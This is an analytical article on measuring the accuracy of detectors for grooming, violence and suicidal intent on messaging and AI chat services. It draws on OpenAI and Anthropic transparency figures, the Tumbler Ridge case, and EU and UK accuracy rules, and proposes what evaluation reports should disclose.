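The first response does so little harm in a false alarm that it justifies a very low threshold. OpenAI tested giving ChatGPT summaries of earlier warning signs in a user's messages, and in everyday chats users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. For suicidal users, the main response is also a change in the reply. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that ChatGPT directs them to a crisis line and that OpenAI does not automatically refer them to the police. Showing a crisis line to a user who doesn't need it does little harm.

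Pausing an account after several ended chats is riskier than it would be if false alarms were independent, because the same user's harmless chats can trigger the software repeatedly. Suppose the software wrongly ends 0.1% of harmless chats and OpenAI pauses an account after three. If the errors were independent, only about one in 6,650 harmless users with 100 chats each would reach three. But a novelist whose chats trigger the software one time in five would almost certainly reach it, even though the third ended chat is hardly more evidence of violence than the first.

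OpenAI also runs a detector that predicts which users are under 18. The company gives those users stricter limits on information about weapons, even when their chats show no sign of violent intent. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age through an outside company, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many adults it misclassifies.

### Reports to NCMEC

OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Several reports can concern the same user or the same piece of content, and the total includes supplementary reports, so it is not a count of offenders.

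Anthropic (2026) sent 15,079 in the same period and gives a partial breakdown:

| Source of the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | 12,614 | 84% |
| Classifier for new CSAM | 2,018 | 13% |
| Grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child | 193 | 1% |
| Not explained | 254 | 2% |

A year earlier, in the first half of 2025, Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content and described hash matching as its only method. The classifier explains little of the increase, because hash matches alone are now 20 times that number. More users, more uploads and a wider search could each have contributed.

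The 193 reports in the third row are the closest figure to a count of grooming on Claude, and they are very few compared with the 11.4 million accounts Anthropic banned in the same six months. An assistant is an unusual place to look for grooming because the child is not usually in the conversation. An offender might ask for help with a message to a child or describe what he has done, and a detector would have to distinguish him from a worried parent asking about the same behaviour.

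The standard for a correct flag also differs from the one in private messaging. OpenAI bans users who break its rules by trying to get ChatGPT to write sexual stories about children, and reports them to NCMEC if apparent CSAM is involved. A flag on such a story can be correct under the company's policy even when there is no real child to protect.

Neither company's transparency page gives the number of flags that reviewers rejected, so outsiders cannot calculate the precision of the classifier for new CSAM. The pages also give no count for terrorism or extremism, although OpenAI's rules forbid using its services for terrorism or violence.

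Anthropic does publish figures on appeals. In the second half of 2025, it banned 1.45 million accounts and reversed about 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals. In the first half of 2026, it reversed 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals. About 3.5% of banned users appealed in both periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3% to 11%. Either a larger share of the bans were mistakes or Anthropic judged appeals more generously. The figures cover every kind of ban, including bans for using Claude from an unsupported country, so they can't be used to estimate errors in detecting violence.

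### How many users are in crisis

Unlike most messaging companies, OpenAI has published an estimate of the prevalence of the problems it looks for. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of weekly users who show signs of a problem. The last column of this table is our own calculation for a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, applied to each group and to planned violence at an assumed prevalence of one in 100,000.

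| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Precision per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 57% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 57% |
| Planning violence (assumed) | 0.001% | – | 0.9% |

On a service with a billion weekly users, 0.15% is 1.5 million people. This is the number of people whose conversations contain certain signs, not the number who are suicidal, since some suicidal users never mention it and some people may write about suicide for other reasons. The user column counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message column also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

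OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures a great deal. It called its estimates an initial analysis and said they might change materially. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which works back from flags to prevalence, shows how much. Suppose that the 0.15% were simply the share of users whom a detector with 90% recall flagged. (OpenAI did not explain how it calculated the figure.)

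| False positive rate | True prevalence | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.17% | 100% |
| 0.05% | 0.11% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 33% |
| 0.15% | 0% | 0% |

A detector that wrongly flags one harmless user in 1,000 would make the problem look nearly three times as common as it is.

OpenAI published neither a recall nor a false positive rate for its detector. In a footnote, it explained that useful recall means tolerating some false positives, and compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The percentages it did publish measure something else. For instance, 91% of GPT-5's replies met OpenAI's standard in a test of more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, which the company chose because they were difficult. This figure doesn't measure how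 well the detector finds suicidal users.

### A billion users

No company has published a prevalence for planned violence, so any example has to assume one. Suppose an assistant has a billion users and one in 100,000 of them, or 10,000 people, is planning violence. A detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would flag 9,000 of those 10,000 people. It would also flag 999,990 people who are not planning violence, or about 111 for each true flag.

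Reviewing these flags at five minutes per user would take about 84,000 hours, a year's work for 50 people. A company the size of OpenAI could afford that, but if the detector raised a million flags every week, the company would need about 2,600 reviewers.

The company could set a stricter threshold. The next table uses the earlier calculation's assumption that the scores of violent and harmless users follow bell curves of equal width.

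| False positive rate | Recall | Planning violence and flagged | Planning violence and missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 999,990 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 74% | 7,430 | 2,570 | 99,999 | 7% |
| 0.001% | 54% | 5,430 | 4,570 | 10,000 | 35% |
| 0.0001% | 35% | 3,510 | 6,490 | 1,000 | 78% |

Moving from the first row to the third means that strangers read the conversations of 990,000 fewer harmless people, but the detector misses another 3,570 people who are planning violence. The harm from missing them depends on how many would have carried out their plans and whether anyone would have stopped them.

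Reviewers apply a second threshold when they decide whom to report. If they reviewed the flags in the first row with the same error rates as the grooming reviewers in the earlier example, the police would receive about 28,500 reports, 70% of them about people who were not planning violence. OpenAI made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about one per five million users if it has a billion users. Even if the 28,500 reports were spread over three months, OpenAI's figure would be less than 1% of that, so either far fewer users are planning violence than the example assumes, or OpenAI's detectors and reviewers report only a small part of what they could.

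### Tumbler Ridge

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports police allegations that an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada, in February 2026 before killing herself. OpenAI's monitoring tools had flagged chats in which she described gun violence, and staff debated whether to contact the Canadian police, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026). The company banned her account in June 2025 but did not report it.

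Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision not to refer the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O’Leary (2026)). The software had flagged the account and a person had reviewed it, but OpenAI found no "credible and imminent planning", which its rules required for a referral. Canada's federal police confirmed that the company contacted them after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

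The detector worked in this case, though critics of lax detection often cite cases like it. The threshold that mattered was the reviewers' strict standard for calling the police. A better classifier would have raised the same flag, and the reviewers would still have had to decide whether to call.

The ban may even have made things worse, because it ended the conversations OpenAI could monitor on that account while nobody outside the company knew about them. The attacker had a second ChatGPT account that OpenAI's system for spotting banned users had missed, and the company found it only after her name became public.

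O'Leary's letter set out what OpenAI had changed or would change:

- OpenAI had already loosened its criteria, so that a user need not state the target, means and timing of an attack before the company refers the case.
- Under these criteria, OpenAI would report the account if it found it today.
- It would set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, as the ministers had asked.
- It would try harder to detect banned users who return, and would periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated detectors.

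The ministers called their meeting with OpenAI "disappointing", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police (Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*).

The new criteria would catch this account, but that is weak evidence that they are better, because OpenAI already knew which account to test them on. Their value also depends on how many other accounts would qualify. Suppose reviewers see 5,000 accounts a year that look just like this one, and one of the owners goes on to attack a school. (OpenAI has not published the real number.) Reporting all of them would send the police 4,999 reports about people who would never have done anything. By the cost rule, that is still worthwhile if the attack is more than 4,999 times as bad as an unnecessary report and the police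 would stop it. Many people would say that an attack that kills eight people is that bad. But to stop it, the police would have to treat the right report as more urgent than the rest, and the reports would all look alike.

Public pressure is likely to push the threshold down, because a missed attack can make international news, while a false report usually affects one person, who may never learn what prompted the police visit.

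### What the police found

OpenAI wrote in October that its referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". It linked to two news reports as support, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Two cases chosen by the company cannot show what share of the more than 200 referrals were right. The post did not say how many referrals led to an arrest. It also gave no figures for earlier quarters, so readers cannot tell whether the looser criteria increased referrals.

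In the known cases, judging whether a flag was right depended heavily on evidence from outside the chat. A 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. When police visited the woman, she had screenshots of his harassing and threatening messages. He pleaded guilty to three felonies in August 2026 and received eight years' probation, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). The flag was clearly right, and police had the screenshots as well as the chat to support it.

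One of the two cases that OpenAI cited is less clear. Rijo reports that Brazilian police arrested a farmer who, they said, had spent two months talking to ChatGPT about murdering his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. They held him for 54 days. His lawyer says he is innocent and objects that OpenAI passed on his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The deputy who read the Florida man's chats also received only the man's messages. OpenAI holds both sides of every conversation, and a reader who sees only the user's side cannot tell whether a violent message was the user's own idea or an answer to something ChatGPT wrote.

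Anthropic reported a Florida woman who allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office and, the next day, that she had a new gun. According to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), investigators wrote that the company's software looks for key phrases and threatening content, and that its reviewers passed the case on. Prosecutors charged her under a state law against written threats of mass shootings. The sheriff said she told investigators she uses AI like a "diary".

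If the detector is meant to find written threats, the flag was correct if she wrote what the police allege. But if it is meant to find planned attacks, the flag may have been a false alarm, and nobody may ever find out, because the arrest would have prevented any attack she was planning.

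## What an evaluation report should disclose

An evaluation report has to start by defining the harm the detector is meant to find. Whether Anthropic's flag on the Florida woman was right, for example, depends on whether the company meant to detect written threats or planned attacks. Most readers then want to know how many flags will be true and how many false, which they can calculate from four numbers: the units scanned, the prevalence, the recall and the false positive rate. All four must be for the same unit, period and threshold. The rest of a good report helps readers judge how far to trust those numbers or describes what happened to the flags afterwards.

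### The list

| What to disclose | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The harm and the unit | Readers multiply a rate per conversation by a number of messages |
| Units scanned | Nobody can turn a percentage into a number of people |
| Threshold, with the share of units it flags | The published error rates may belong to a different setting |
| Raw counts behind every ratio | "87%" could mean 870 out of 1,000 or 13 out of 15 |
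| False positive rate, its upper bound, and the number and kinds of harmless examples | A test on easy examples passes for a test on real chats |
| Recall, and how evaluators looked for missed cases | A detector that misses most of the abuse looks as good as one that finds it |
| Prevalence, its interval and its source | Readers have to guess it |
| Precision at several stated prevalences | Readers apply one service's precision to another |
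| Precision before and after human review | Supporters quote the second figure and critics the first |
| Who judged the flags, and how often the judges agreed | Disagreements between people look like facts about the software |
| Results by language and group | A good average hides a group with mostly false alarms |
| Dates, and any change of software or threshold | Old results pass for current ones |
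| What happened after referral | Reports to the police look like solved crimes |

A report should state how many units in a million the detector flags at its threshold, as well as the threshold score, because a detector's scores have no fixed meaning. Huang and colleagues found this with their own detector of price moves. Its threshold was ten standard deviations, but it flagged 36% of ordinary periods because it compared a two-minute move with the typical variation in one second. A version that allowed for the longer time flagged only 0.27%, although its threshold was three standard deviations. In a simulation where 2% of periods contained a real event, precision was 5% for the first version and 88% for the second.

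Reports should include counts because they show how uncertain a ratio is. If reviewers confirmed 870 of 1,000 flags, the true precision is probably between 85% and 89%. If they confirmed 13 of 15, it could be anywhere from 62% to 96%. The number of harmless examples matters for the same reason. Abbasi and colleagues estimated that their commercial monitor would have a precision of 32% if 2% of sessions were hijacked, but they had only 392 harmless sessions of the relevant kind, and their interval ran from 20% to 59%. They recommend publishing precision at several stated prevalences and a separate false positive rate for each kind of harmless example.

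Averages can also mislead. Across the three groups of days that Huang and colleagues scanned, 59% of all flags were false, but the rates for individual groups ranged from 0% to 81.7%. A messaging company could mislead readers in the same way by publishing a single precision figure for all its apps and languages.

Few evaluations disclose even part of this list. Pollanen notes that the main studies of risk tools for US courts usually report the area under the ROC curve but rarely the precision at the threshold in use. He suggests converting precision to the number of people a court must detain to prevent one violent offence, which is 1 divided by the precision. The equivalent for message scanning is the number of flagged conversations a reviewer reads for each true case, which is 112 in the ten-million example.

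### Why recall is the hardest number to get

Reviewers already read the flagged conversations, but recall also depends on the grooming conversations the detector missed, which nobody has read. In the example of ten million conversations, 100 missed grooming conversations are among the 9,899,110 unflagged ones. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain 0.1 of them on average, so about nine samples in ten would contain none.

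Reviewers who read a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would probably find no missed cases, even if the detector had caught only 500 of the 1,000 cases instead of 900. The sample would then contain 0.5 missed cases on average, and about six times out of ten it would contain none. By the rule of three, a sample with no missed cases shows only that the detector missed fewer than about 3,000. If it caught 900, its recall is therefore at least 23%. To find ten of the 100 cases that this detector missed, reviewers would have to read almost a million conversations. At five minutes each, that would take about 50 people a year.

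Missed grooming cases are harder to count than tumours missed in cancer screening. A patient whose tumour was missed will usually fall ill and return to a doctor, but many abused children never tell anyone.

### Sampling by score

Evaluators can use the detector's scores to estimate how many cases it misses. The detector scores every conversation, including those it does not flag, and most missed cases should score not far below the threshold. Evaluators can divide the unflagged conversations into bands by score, read a larger share of the high-scoring bands, and then correct the estimate for this uneven sampling.

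The next table shows how the 100 missed cases are spread over the bands if the scores follow the bell curves used earlier to calculate the effect of a higher threshold. Reviewers read 100,000 conversations in total, about as many as the detector flagged.

| Score band | Unflagged conversations | Missed cases | Conversations read | Cases found, on average | Cases that each find represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
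| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 40 | 10,000 | 4 | 10 |
| Middle | 800,000 | 50 | 40,000 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Lowest | 9 million | 10 | 50,000 | 0.06 | 180 |

The last column is the weight, the number of conversations in the band divided by the number that reviewers read. To estimate the missed cases, evaluators multiply the number of cases found in each band by the band's weight and add the results. If reviewers find four cases in the top band, three in the middle and none in the lowest, the estimate is 4 × 10 + 3 × 20 = 100 missed cases, and recall is 900 / (900 + 100), or 90%. Without the weights, evaluators would apply the sample's rate of seven cases in 100,000 to all the unflagged conversations, which would give an estimate of almost 700 missed cases and a recall of 56%.

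A plain random sample of the same size would contain one missed case on average instead of six or seven. It would have to be about three times as large to give an equally precise estimate.

Researchers have tested this kind of sampling on less rare targets. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a classifier for text from a central bank's talks with firms. Its evaluators took 60 passages from each tenth of the score range. Over 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the recall estimate was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines bands with sampling by score to estimate how often classifiers make mistakes. The method was about nine times as efficient as random sampling on images of handwritten digits, but it did worse than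 sampling by score alone on a smaller set of digits. The rarest errors in the paper's tests affected 0.44% of cases, which is 44 times the rate of grooming in the example.

The method depends on the scores being roughly in the right order. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), which applies a similar correction to rare categories, warns that many neural networks' scores are poor estimates of probability, especially for these categories. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's proof that the estimate is right on average also requires every item to have some chance of selection. A provider that skipped the lowest band would be assuming that it contains no abuse.

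Even if reviewers read 50,000 conversations from the lowest band and find no cases, the band could still contain up to 540, in which case the detector's recall would be 58% instead of 90%. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would set a tighter limit on missed cases, because about 91,000 of them would come from that band. Sampling by score works well for counting near misses but poorly for finding grooming that the detector mistakes for ordinary chat.

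Providers should therefore add a check that does not depend on the scores. They could take grooming cases that reached the police another way, for example because a child told a parent, and count how many the detector had flagged. Nobody would have to read a stranger's messages. The sample would be small, though, and would leave out children who never told anyone.

### What EU law requires now

Article 3(1)(g)(vii) of *Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* required providers to publish a report by 31 January each year. It had to include the type and volume of data they processed, the cases they identified, users' complaints and their outcomes, and the error ratios that the 2026 law also requires.

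Neither law defines the error ratio, but the standard form for the 2021 law does. In the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2916* (2024), the error rate is the number of flags that reviewers reject divided by the number of flags, which is 100% minus precision. The form would give readers a good part of the list for images, but much less for grooming:

| Item on the list | Images and videos | Grooming |
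|---|---|---|
| Unit of the flags | File | User account |
| Volume scanned | Number of files | Bytes of text |
| Counts of flags and rejected flags | Yes | Yes |
| Precision before review | Yes | Yes |
| False positive rate | Readers can estimate it | Readers can't calculate it |
| Threshold | No | No |
| Recall | No | No |
| Results by language | No | No |

For grooming, the units don't match, so a reader could use the form to work out the number of false flags per gigabyte of text, but not the chance that the software will flag an innocent person. The form also counts accounts flagged "as either having solicited a child or being solicited as a child", so one grooming conversation can produce two true flags, or one if only one of the two people is in the EU. Including the number of accounts scanned would fix most of these problems.

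The form's error rate also treats unreviewed flags as correct, and a provider may review only some of its flags. If reviewers check 100 of 1,000 flags and reject ten, the form gives an error rate of 1%, although 10% of the checked flags were wrong. Readers can correct for this because providers must also enter the number of flags they reviewed.

No provider used the form for 2023 or 2024. They said it came too late, but that reason could not apply to the reports due in January 2026. According to the European Commission, only LinkedIn and Microsoft gave any volumes, and Microsoft gave worldwide totals with no figure for the EU. None of the five providers gave a separate error figure for each of its technologies, although the form requires this. Draft amendments to the 2021 regulation, which are not law, would have allowed fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, including for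 failing to use the form.

Member states also had to publish how many reports they received, how many children they identified and how many people they convicted. These statistics do not include how many of the people reported turned out to be innocent. The data are also poor. NCMEC counted 108,800 reports concerning Poland in 2023, while Poland told the Commission that it had received 117. Germany said it could not provide its own statistics because voluntary detection had no legal basis there.

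Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online services, requires companies to publish reports on content moderation at least once a year. For automated tools, the reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", but the article defines neither term. A company could report the share of all messages classified correctly, which in the ten-million example would be 99.99% for software that never flags anything. It does not have to report prevalence or recall, so the accuracy figure is of little use for a rare harm. Very large platforms must also break their figures down by official EU language, which the form for child abuse does not require.

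### "Sufficiently reliable"

The Commission's proposed permanent law would let authorities order providers to use detection technology. Article 10(3)(d) would require the technology to be "sufficiently reliable", meaning that it limits errors "to the maximum extent possible". The 2021 regulation had almost the same wording. This standard compares a detector with the best one available, so a grooming detector that was wrong about 99 flags in 100 would arguably pass if it were the best on the market.

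Recital 28 of the proposal is more useful. As Wilde describes it, authorities would regularly check false positive and false negative rates on anonymised, representative samples. Readers need those two rates (the false negative rate is 100% minus recall), the number of units scanned and an estimate of prevalence. They could calculate the other measures from these four numbers.

The Council deleted these orders from its version in November 2025 and would have the Commission assess within three years whether they are necessary and feasible, including how reliable and accurate the available technologies are. To do that properly, the Commission would need recall and threshold figures, which its own form does not require.

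### The UK's accuracy standards

The UK has chosen to approve detection technologies before anyone uses them. Under section 121 of the Online Safety Act, the communications regulator Ofcom can order a service to use detection technology that meets "minimum standards of accuracy", as Ofcom's *Technology accreditation feasibility study report* explains. An order can cover private messages if it concerns child sexual abuse, but only public content if it concerns terrorism. The government published the standards on 4 September 2026 in *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content*, after Ofcom gave its advice in May.

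Ofcom advised auditing the evidence that a developer submits. It rejected compulsory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). According to Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), the National Crime Agency wanted test sets with a stated ratio of illegal to harmless material. Ofcom agreed that detectors would mostly scan harmless content and that a test set would ideally reflect this, but its advice does not require any particular test set or ratio.

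X, formerly Twitter, asked for continuous evaluation on its own service. Ofcom replied that when it approves a technology, it does not yet know which service will use it. It may consider a compatibility test before it orders a particular service to use the technology. That is a reasonable ground for leaving out prevalence, which nobody can know before the service is chosen, but a weaker one for leaving out a common test of recall and false positives, which would let services compare products. Under the scheme as Ofcom advised it, a grooming detector could be approved without anyone publishing a figure that would let an outsider calculate how often it will be wrong.

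Another respondent showed why a report has to define the harm a classifier is meant to detect. A classifier built to detect sexual extortion may label an attempt to get sexual pictures from a child as harmless. On a test set that mixes the two, its recall would look poor even if it detected extortion well.

### Can anyone measure errors on material that nobody has seen?

Wilde thinks the "sufficiently reliable" test can't be applied to new images and grooming. The proposal sets the same standard for detecting them as for detecting known images, although nobody has a representative sample to test the detectors on. She thinks better models couldn't solve this problem, because there is "no quantity there to improve".

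This goes too far, because a test of the false positive rate needs only harmless material, which is plentiful. Wilde herself quotes the rates that prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia measured.

Her argument is stronger for recall, but it doesn't rule out every measurement. "New" material is material not yet on a list, and some of it will be on one next year. A tester could train a classifier on abuse images that the police identified before 2025 and test it on images they first found later on seized devices. This would measure recall on material that was new to the classifier. The same test works for grooming, where every conversation is new but the offenders' tactics often repeat.

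Such a test leaves out abuse that the police never find. Wilde refers to a method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 50 of 1,000 seized images are each the only one from their series of abuse, then about 5% of further images should come from series that the police have not seen. The method estimates how much is missing but not what it is, and it assumes that the mix of material stays the same, which fails when offenders change their tactics to avoid detection. So nobody can promise a recall for next year, but a provider can report last year's recall on the cases that came to light.

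Independent testing is difficult even for known images. Wilde writes that outside researchers can't access the database PhotoDNA uses, and nobody has published the method behind a widely quoted claim of one false positive in a trillion.

### Registering the test in advance

Wilde proposes separate rules for known and new material. For known material, providers would regularly publish their detectors' performance on unfiltered traffic. For new material, no authority could order detection until someone had registered a convincing validation design, a plan that sets out who will establish the truth about the material, how and when they will do it, and what they will compare it with.

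The proposal makes sense even though her claim of impossibility is too strong. A company that chooses its measure after seeing the results can pick the most flattering one. LinkedIn's 44 unconfirmed files from 2021 could be reported as either 0.0006% or 59%, depending on the measure. Registration has restrained researchers elsewhere. Huang and colleagues registered in advance that they would claim a fast market reaction only if their measure reached 0.30, and they dropped the claim when it came out at 0.068.

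Registering a plan does not guarantee that it is good, and Wilde does not propose a pass mark. The plan should also state how many false alarms per true flag would make the provider switch the detector off. Her rule applies only to detection orders, so it would have no effect if the Council succeeds in deleting them. For voluntary scanning, the 2021 regulation required providers to assess the data-protection risks of each technology and consult the supervisory authority before using it. The authority could ask for the validation design during that consultation.

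### Objections

The most serious objection is privacy. Measuring recall as in the table of score bands would require reviewers to read 100,000 private conversations that the software had not flagged, nearly all of them harmless. This would expose up to 200,000 more people, which critics of scanning could hardly welcome. Volunteers could donate chats to measure the false positive rate, but teenagers who flirt online are unlikely to volunteer, and their chats matter most for that rate. Police cases that came to light in other ways are a better source for recall. A provider unwilling to read unflagged messages can also report "recall unknown", which would be honest and would stop it from claiming that the detector finds most abuse.

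Testing on real abuse material also raises a legal problem. The National Crime Agency asked Ofcom who could lawfully supply, check and store it for testing. A police force or hotline that already holds the material could run the developer's software on its own computers and publish the results. The agency thought testing every product on the same real material could help build trust.

Companies may also object that disclosure helps offenders, and some details would. A table of the phrases or tactics that a detector misses would show offenders how to avoid it, so a provider should give that only to the supervisory authority. The overall recall is less useful to a groomer because it doesn't reveal which messages get through. Publishing it could still push offenders towards services with low recall, but they can already read in the Commission's 2025 report that Yubo was the only one of the five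 companies to report looking for grooming.

The remaining objection is cost. Providers already have most of the items on the list in their records, including the volume scanned, the flags, the reviewers' decisions, the languages and the dates. Measuring agreement between reviewers would also cost little, since a second person could reread 1,000 flags in about 80 hours. Measuring recall would cost more because reviewing the sample of 100,000 conversations would take five people a year, a small expense for Meta or Google but a large one for a small app. Small providers could share a test set and, for their own traffic, report only the results they already have. Google told Ofcom that performance figures for UK users alone might be difficult to produce. A regulator could accept figures for a larger region as long as the provider named it.

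### "87% accurate", rewritten

Yubo's 87% is the share of grooming flags that its moderators confirmed. An imaginary messaging service that has advertised its detector as "87% accurate" decides to publish everything on the list. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Item | Disclosure (invented numbers) |
|---|---|
| Harm and unit | An adult seeking sexual contact with a child; one conversation between two accounts |
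| Dates | 1 January to 30 June 2026, with the same software and threshold throughout |
| Volume | 40 million conversations |
| Threshold | Flags 25 conversations in a million, or 1,000 in total |
| Precision before review | 87%: moderators confirmed 870 flags and rejected 130 (interval 85–89%) |
| False positive rate | 130 in 40 million, or about one in 308,000; at most one in 259,000 |
| What the false alarms were | 70 flirting teenagers, 35 relatives or family friends, 25 adult couples |
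| Missed cases | Moderators read 60,000 unflagged conversations in three score bands and found 35 cases, which represent about 360 |
| Recall | 71% if the lowest band contains no grooming, but possibly as low as 17%, because a sample of 30,000 from that band could have missed 3,900 cases |
| Separate check on recall | The detector had flagged 29 of 50 cases that police learned of from children or parents, or 58% (interval 44–71%) |
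| Prevalence | Best estimate one conversation in 33,000, from confirmed flags and estimated misses; possible range one in 46,000 to one in 7,800 |
| Precision elsewhere | About 40% where grooming is ten times rarer, and 6% where it is 100 times rarer |
| Precision after review | About 94%: a second moderator, who did not know the first decision, reread 200 confirmed flags and rejected 12 |
| Language | French: 546 of 600 flags confirmed (91%). English: 220 of 250 (88%). All others: 104 of 150 (69%) |
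| After referral | 870 reports. Police have replied about 300: 90 investigations, 150 with too little information, 40 duplicates, 20 not criminal |

The old slogan was true, and it is now one row of the table. Users who write in neither French nor English would learn that nearly a third of the flags in their languages are wrong. Parents would learn that the detector may miss most of the grooming on the service. If the company had only a few lines, it could write: "In six months, our software flagged 1,000 of 40 million conversations as possible grooming. Moderators judged that 870 were and 130 were not. We estimate that it missed at least 360 more, and it may have missed thousands."
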